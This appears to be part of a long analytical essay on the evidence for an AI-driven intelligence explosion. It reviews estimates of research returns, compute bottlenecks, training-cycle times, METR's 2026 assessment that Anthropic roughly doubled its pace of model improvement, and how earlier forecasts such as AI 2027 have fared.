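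Epoch AI has published estimates on both sides of the threshold. Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs in 2024 and got a central value below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, got higher values for image recognition and language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected these figures and added his own:

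| Estimate | Software studied | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, for Forethought | Several areas | | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

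Only one of these ranges lies wholly above 1. Aschenbrenner's rough estimate of about 2 used the same method with cruder numbers.

Tadepalli's calculation shows how little separates speeding up from running into limits. He started with the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, which fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Because that figure came from a few models over a short period, he combined it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowered it to about 2.5. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Converted to continuous growth rates, the two figures are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07.

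### Why growing computing power makes r hard to measure

Like Aschenbrenner, Tadepalli counted only staff as research input, not the growing supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose software efficiency tripled each year while staff grew 2.3-fold and computing power for experiments grew 3.3-fold. If staff growth alone produced the gains, r would be about 1.3; if growth in computing power alone did, r would be about 0.9. Because both inputs rose over the same years, it is hard to tell from the historical record which of them produced the gains.

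Knowing r for staff and chips together would not be enough either, because a software intelligence explosion increases research labour but not chips. Suppose the two matter equally. Doubling labour alone would then multiply research input by the square root of 2, an increase of only 41%. With chips fixed, research input would rise with the square root of S, so r would have to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. Four of the five central estimates in the table would be well below that threshold, and the fifth, 1.89, would be just below it.

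Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring growth in research input as an average of the growth in staff, experimental computing power and AI labour, weighted by what companies spend on each. They do not know the weights because companies do not publish them. They assume that research input and efficiency both tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. But estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary. One is 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training leading models, and another is tenfold for the whole process. With the same growth in research input, r would be 0.8 under the first estimate and 2.1 under the second.

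### The compute bottleneck

How much extra labour can achieve on a fixed supply of chips depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). With equal weights for labour and computing power, a standard formula for research input is

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments, both measured as multiples of their starting levels. An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, and the formula becomes R = 2/(1/L + 1/C). If C stays at 1, ten times the labour gives 1.82 times the research input, 100 times the labour gives 1.98 times, and unlimited labour only doubles it. With λ at 0.6, doubling research input would speed up progress by about 50%.

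The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research input with unlimited labour and fixed computing power |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If σ is below 1, research input always has a ceiling. As input approaches it, the growing difficulty of research slows progress, however large r is. But a 512-fold ceiling might not matter until long after an intelligence explosion had transformed the field, so knowing that σ is below 1 does little to settle whether one would happen.

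In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, a measure of how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They inferred it from how companies respond to changes in relative prices. If computing power becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers, a company with a σ of 2 will use about 20% more of it per researcher, while one with a σ of 0.5 will use only about 5% more.

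Fitting two versions of the model produced opposite results. In the baseline version, labour and computing power are substitutes, so plentiful labour could make up for scarce chips. In the "frontier experiments" version, which accounts for the growing size of leading models, they are complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back.

The difference comes from how computing power is measured. A company with 100 times as much of it can run 100 times as many experiments of a fixed size. But if its leading models also need 100 times as much, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Counting fixed-size experiments suggests that companies greatly increased the number available to each researcher as chips became cheaper. Counting full-size experiments removes much of that increase. Which count is right depends on how much small experiments reveal about large models, and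 that can't be determined from spending data. Whitfill and Wu later wrote a paper with Cunningham and colleagues in which they call the earlier findings inconclusive.

Forethought responds to the bottleneck argument by pointing out that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If small experiments are good enough, doubling S doubles both the number of automated researchers and the number of experiments they can run on the same chips. Research input then doubles regardless of the elasticity, so the original condition, r above 1, applies again. This response fails if useful experiments must be as large as the company's biggest training runs.

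Some evidence suggests that large experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scales. Some improvements therefore need more computing power to be useful, and automated researchers with no new chips might find such ideas without being able to use them. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If chips became scarce, companies would look harder for methods that don't require more chips, and nobody knows how many such methods there are.

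Ho and Whitfill think experiments are the best way to settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams different, randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Using AI labour instead of people would make such a trial cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would separate the effects of researchers and computing power, which have nearly always grown together.

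### The time it takes to train a model

The growth formula treats research as continuous, so every improvement immediately helps with the next, but many improvements help only after a company has trained a new model. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time it takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that whether growth could become infinite depends more on the generation time than on the size of each improvement.

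Suppose each generation is ten times as capable as the last and takes three months to build. After a year the system is 10,000 times as capable, and after two years 100 million times, but its capability would still be finite on every date. For capability to become infinite by some date, infinitely many generations would have to fit into a limited time. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

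Eth and Davidson accept that training takes months but think companies could shorten it. If software becomes four times as efficient, a company can train a model with twice the effective compute of the last one in half the time. Repeating this would cut a three-month run to six weeks and then to three weeks, and even an endless series of such runs would take six months in total. But half of each efficiency gain, measured in doublings, goes into speed, so each new model is a smaller advance than it could have been.

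Ord doubts that generation times can shrink towards zero. Some self-improvement loops are already very quick, such as an AI rewriting the program that gives it tools and instructions. But he expects these loops to run out of improvements unless the underlying model changes. He thinks progress might accelerate as automation shortens each generation, settle at a very fast but steady growth rate, and then level off.

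This is a good argument against the most extreme versions of FOOM, but a much weaker one against an intelligence explosion that compresses years of progress into months. Ord himself points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take only a year.

### Tasks that resist automation

The simple model also assumes that AI can do all the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work each chip does on those tasks. He finds that growth can keep accelerating only if both improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone don't speed up the tasks left to people, which then limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

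In this model, research can keep speeding up without AI automating every task, as long as the remaining share shrinks quickly. The maximum speedup at a given level of automation depends on how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. If it can't at all, automating 90% of the work speeds up research by at most ten times. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity between tasks, 0.61, the limit at 90% is about 370 times.

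No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so he estimated capability from METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests. On his assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do, so three doublings would leave them with about 6% of it. After excluding the part of the trend that came from more computing power, he found capability returns of 3.45, against a threshold of 1. Efficiency returns were only 1.07, the figure for r in the table above.

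Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His model does not include the bottleneck in computing power for experiments, and that bottleneck could make an explosion less likely. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that better data on efficiency would be especially useful.

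The high figure for capability may be too optimistic. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, but a short task can be hard to automate for other reasons. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code yet release software only moderately faster.

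If this work took up 5% of research time, never shrank and could not be replaced by anything else, research could speed up at most 20-fold. That would still compress years into months, but the speed-up could not keep growing. Narayanan's argument therefore bears more on how far the loop could go than on whether it could start.

Progress could also come in spurts if AI is good at only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half the computing power needed for training. If AI cut one of them to almost nothing but could not improve the other, overall efficiency would only double. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as efficient, however many automated programmers work on it.

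*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, argues that adding agents and computing power to a problem brings more loss and repetition. In the growth model, that would mean a lower λ, and halving λ halves r. Copies of one AI system could easily duplicate one another's work more than human researchers do. But they might share results more quickly, and there is little evidence yet on which effect is larger.

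The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks AI research will be easier to automate than these objections suggest. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes his comparison with mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research also has results that a system can check, so it can practise thousands of times. This is true of many parts of the work, such as making code run faster. But testing an idea about training may require a large experiment, which uses much more compute than checking a proof, so the comparison partly depends on there being no compute bottleneck.

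Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, partly agrees with the sceptics, saying that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at real jobs.

A shortage of data might have a similar effect, since AI companies have few records of how people do most jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this would slow an explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in a narrow set of skills, such as coding and mathematics, than across the whole range of human work.

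### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad argued more broadly against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time. Such growth is rare, so Thorstad thought anyone who predicts it needs unusually good evidence. He concluded that Chalmers and Bostrom had not provided it.

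He also gave reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and computers face physical limits. Intelligence also seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, the computing power available to chess programs has grown exponentially, while their ratings have risen roughly in a straight line.

Ord's paper contains a good reply to the chess example. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in those odds. Neither is obviously the natural measure of intelligence, so chess ratings alone cannot show that intelligence grows slowly.

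Thorstad's other reasons correspond to quantities in the models, including a large β and a low σ. Researchers can try to measure these quantities, which strengthens his case but also means that philosophy alone cannot settle the question. Estimates of r so far are too uncertain to meet his standard of evidence for a long period of accelerating growth. However, a more modest intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen in months, could end after a few orders of magnitude, so claiming one requires less evidence.

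### Is the loop strong enough now?

In September 2026 Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. According to Smith, Naam's main reasons for doubt were that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should bring a smaller speed-up, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating, though he still expected it to be very rapid.

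Naam's chart of the loop's strength credits a model from the Elasticity Institute, the group to which Cunningham and colleagues belong. Their own paper gives a smaller gap. They multiply three numbers:

1. Returns to research (r), which they put at 1.
2. The response of research effort to more capable AI.
3. The response of AI capability to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, so the second number must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

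To see whether it does, they compared two Anthropic models released more than a year apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which differ by 16 points. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period. Later, Anthropic staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high.

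In this model, 16 points would have to multiply research effort by about 12 for the loop to sustain itself. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, 16 points would multiply effort by only 1.3 to 1.6. That is plausible if staff overestimate their gains, or if faster coding leaves them waiting for experiments. The difference between Naam's pessimistic view and the smaller gap may therefore depend mainly on how well researchers' sense of working faster reflects the whole company's output.

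Even if the feedback loop is weak today, it could strengthen. Cunningham and colleagues expect each advance in AI to speed up research more than the last, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. After Naam wrote, METR reported that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. This weakens his point that the expected acceleration had not appeared, but it does not show that progress would keep speeding up without more chips and staff.

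According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a conclusion in November that was close to Naam's. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. The growth model predicts rising costs whenever β is above zero, so rising costs alone do not show that r is below 1.

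Whether the current loop is strong enough for an explosion also depends on the estimate of r. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, the requirement falls from 15% a point to about 8%, and the 9% from Anthropic's survey would already be enough. With the 0.83 from chess programs, the requirement rises to almost 19%. Ord adds that even an exact measurement over a limited period could not confirm or rule out an explosion, because the strength of the loop can change as AI improves.

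## How much is AI speeding up AI research so far?

The most thorough answer comes from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI probably caused most of the gain. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

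### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and went through internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

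The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it rose afterwards. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, so Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in a single year. Several other figures from the assessment have circulated, and they measure different things:

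| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Main estimate |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | 95% confidence interval around the main estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Spread of results when METR analysed the data in other ways |
| 1.4 times | Estimate when models from all developers are included |
| 1.3 to 3 times | Values that would not surprise METR, all things considered |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls the last range a confidence interval, but it is METR's overall judgement, not a statistical result.

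A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR offered two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than other companies do. The published figures therefore support a real but possibly modest acceleration, and the case for a doubling depends heavily on METR's interpretation of material that nobody else outside Anthropic can see. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. AI may be improving more slowly at messier work, such as deciding when to abandon a line of research.

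METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The pace had risen to 1.9 times the old one, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit now are redacted.

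*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers, however, described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the dispute about scarce chips, but Anthropic redacted the details.

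Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped, partway through, a planned check of how it divides its chips between capabilities and safety. METR accepted free tokens for the work but no payment. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

Anthropic could benefit from either a high or a low figure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like evidence of rapid progress. Amodei was also asking for a slowdown, which is easier to justify if AI is speeding up its own development. But a high figure brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety rules that triggers additional duties.

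### What Anthropic had published in June

Five months earlier, Anthropic had released internal figures with its article on AI that builds AI. All of them show increases, but none directly measures the speed of research.

| Measure | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, from low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
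| Merged code per engineer | 8 times the earlier level | Same, and Anthropic states the baseline in two ways |
| Poll of 130 research staff | Median estimate of 4 times the output, compared with having no AI | Self-reported |
| Choosing the next research step | Claude beat the researcher in 51% of 129 cases, later in 64% | Claude judged the answers |
| Speeding up training code | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | Goal and measure fixed in advance |

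The code figure has two baselines, 2024 and the whole of 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and then rose during 2025, so the two baselines cannot both give exactly 8. This discrepancy matters less than the difficulty of judging what a line of code is worth.

The test of research decisions comes closest to the skill that AI 2027 calls research taste. Anthropic took real sessions in which a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction before recovering. It gave several models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

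Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so 64% does not mean that Claude usually has better judgement than its users. The improvement between models is more informative. But with 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and a Claude judge may favour Claude's writing.

In the training-code test, Claude receives a program that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, so Claude's 52-fold speedup is far beyond what people manage in a working day. It doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast, because its engineers have already spent years optimising its own training code, while the test's starting program evidently left much room for improvement.

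Anthropic also let a group of agents run a whole safety research project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, costing about $18,000 in computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is slight evidence that cheap experiments on small models can mislead.

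The fourfold estimate in the staff poll met the most doubt, and Anthropic itself expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, argues that the number, taken literally, means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without it. The post calls this "serial labor acceleration" and describes a fourfold value as very unlikely.

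METR had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, which appeared in the company's February risk report. In a May 2026 review of the report, METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way because it was small, had coarse answer options and relied on a kind of estimate that people make badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The same month, METR published a broader survey of engineers and researchers. Respondents estimated that AI had tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Value rose less than speed because people use AI partly to do things that were not worth doing before.

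### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implied. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, but his note shows where the gains get lost.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not helped with anything else. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's total output then rises by

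U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that people once spent writing it. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

How much AI speeds up research depends little on whether extra code can take the place of extra thinking. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other work and spend only 17% of it coding. An eightfold increase in code then means that they write it about 23 times as fast, and they get 2.75 times as much done. If code is a very good substitute, they spend 95% of their time coding, write code only 4.2 times as fast, and get about 3.1 times as much done.

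The estimate depends more on the value of the new code. AI helps most with routine code, where mistakes do little harm, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's line count by a factor of 1.83, the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and researchers get only about twice as much done.

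People also use AI for work that would not have been worth paying for before. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists this as work that would not otherwise have been done, so Claude did not save the company four years.

Kwa estimated a speedup of about 2.5 times for an individual researcher. Research as a whole speeds up less because it also needs chips for experiments. To account for this, he used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55. Under this formula, a 2.83-fold increase in labour makes research 1.77 times as fast. On these assumptions, producing eight times as much code makes research a little under twice as fast, and doubling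 the pace would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive.

After METR's assessment, Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, ran this kind of calculation backwards. She asked how productive Anthropic's researchers must have become for overall progress to double:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast.
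2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary gain might be about ten times.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her own estimate. The match is less impressive than it looks, because staff estimates have tended to be too high and she calls her figure very uncertain.

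Kwa's figure of 2.5 and Cotra's of 10 refer to different periods and different models, and Kwa counted only help with coding, but the gap is still large. If Cotra is right, the average researcher at Anthropic became several times more productive between the spring and the autumn. If Kwa's range still held in October, either METR's doubling is smaller than it looks or it has another cause.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

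In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. According to the summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the company's merged code.

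Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of Anthropic's report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

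The public wording was accurate but incomplete. The phrase "about 2, and possibly more" would have given readers a very different impression, and Anthropic's rules apply once the speedup reaches a doubling. According to Chan and Huamani, METR wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed it by November. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its share sale that same week, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

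### Trials with and without AI

Surveys and company data don't show what the same people would have done without AI, a problem that a randomised trial avoids. METR ran one between February and June 2025, letting experienced open-source developers use AI on a randomly chosen set of tasks. They took about 20% longer when they could use it.

That result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, since the models involved are several generations old. The trial also found that the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, and this finding is still relevant. People can evidently be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, as well as by how much, which is one reason to be careful with the figures of 4 and 12 times that Anthropic's staff report.

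METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they came to consider its data unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who expected AI to help them most were probably the most likely to decline, so the trial would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who applied. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so it was hard to measure how long each task took.

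The refusals suggest that developers value AI highly, but don't show how much faster it makes them. Developers were just as convinced of its benefits in early 2025, when it was slowing them down. Since then, however, the tools have become able to do hours of work alone, and developers have had far more practice using them.

### Time horizons outgrow the test

METR's time horizons are the longest-running public measure of the skills that AI research needs. For years they doubled about every seven months, but by 2026 they were doubling roughly every four, according to Anthropic. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

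That post predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been expanding reinforcement learning much faster than their total spending on chips. They cannot keep doing that once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget. If that is right, the fast growth in time horizons would be a temporary effect of a new training method, and AI's help with research may not have caused any of it.

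It is hard to tell from a few models whether progress is accelerating. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. Task length rose 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, which would mean growth slowed, but three models are too few to support that conclusion.

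The measurements have also become much less certain. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long and models were close to solving all of them. For the next model, Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours.

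By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. This makes it harder to tell whether their improvement is accelerating, as the AI 2027 model assumed it would.

### How the forecasts have done

The measurements can be used to check some of the dates and multipliers that forecasters gave in 2024 and 2025. AI 2027's multiplier has to be converted first, because it covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 treats as about half of progress, while METR measured progress as a whole. If algorithms supply half of normal progress and the other half hasn't sped up, an overall pace of 1.7 times normal means that algorithms are improving about 2.4 times as fast as normal.

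| Forecast | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024): AI does most of an engineer's work in 2026/27 and speeds up research 1.5–2 times | Over 80% of merged code at Anthropic, and a pace about 1.7 times the old one because of AI | On time |
| AI 2027's story (April 2025): multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027 | About 2.4 in the year to October 2026 | On time, or AI arrived somewhat early |
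| AI 2027's original timelines model: progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022 | One of its own forecasters estimated a gain of 3–30% from AI tools | Too fast |
| AI Futures Project (December 2025): coding fully automated about three to five years later than in the old model | Its team now expects even better AI in 2027 | Looks too slow, but not settled |
| AI 2027's story: superhuman coder in March 2027 | Not yet due | Open |
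| Aschenbrenner: automated researchers make algorithmic progress ten times faster | No company has fully automated its research | Untestable so far |

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published its own comparison, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that an AI-driven pace of 1.7 is five months ahead of the scenario. A rough check gives a similar answer. If the scenario's multiplier rises smoothly from 1.5 to 3 over 2026, it passes 2.4 around September. METR's index covers the year to October 2026, whose midpoint is April, about five months earlier. But METR's 80% refers to the current acceleration, and if 1.7 describes October alone, Anthropic was roughly level with the scenario.

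The result led the team to bring its forecasts forward. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They acknowledged that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors. They also based this large shift on one assessment of one company, and had to take most of the key evidence on trust.

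Other specialists had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 times in one model's documentation to about 1.7 times in another's. Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that so many people were surprised, since company staff had been saying for months that progress was accelerating.

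The forecasts that can be checked so far are all about the lead-up to an intelligence explosion, specifically whether AI would be useful to researchers by about now. Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 did well on these forecasts, better than many of their critics and some of their own later revisions. Both texts make their boldest claims about what happens once AI does all the research, and no measurement from 2026 could confirm or refute those claims.

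### A one-off gain or a loop

A single year in which AI doubles the speed of research doesn't show whether progress will continue at a steady, faster rate or keep accelerating. It would keep accelerating if the gains fed back strongly enough into further research.

A third possibility is that AI's help had little to do with the speedup. Soon after METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that progress in the leading models had sped up once before. In the second half of 2024, the capability index began rising about twice as fast. That change came from OpenAI's models and coincided with the introduction of reasoning models, which rely on reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed it to coding agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed one of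 about the same size in late 2025.

Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have done so later, so the overall frontier has not sped up twice and is not moving at four times its original pace. This is a serious alternative, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. It fits less well with OpenAI's perplexity figures, which Cotra and Denain found improving about seven times as fast after early 2026. Perplexity reflects the stage of training before reinforcement learning, so late adoption of reasoning cannot explain that change. Larger training runs or help from AI might.

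Anthropic's curve may reflect both a one-time jump and faster growth. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's graph and found that a jump when the larger Mythos models appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. A jump alone does not, because Anthropic's newer internal models keep improving faster than the old trend. On this reading, some of the 1.9 figure comes from a single increase in model size, which Anthropic would have to repeat to get the same gain again.

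Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour leads to more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's results greatly strengthen the case for the first link. For the second, he thinks they rule out only the extreme view that scarce chips would prevent even a doubling, since a doubling has now happened. Chips could still become the limit a little later, which he always considered more likely.

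Davidson argues that if AI contributed little to the recent acceleration, then Anthropic got more progress from each unit of effort than before, which would strengthen the third link instead of the first. He therefore thinks that a sceptic about AI's help still has to take the loop somewhat more seriously. This is right only if the higher returns last. A training method that gives one burst of easy gains would raise the measured return for a year, after which it would fall back to its earlier level.

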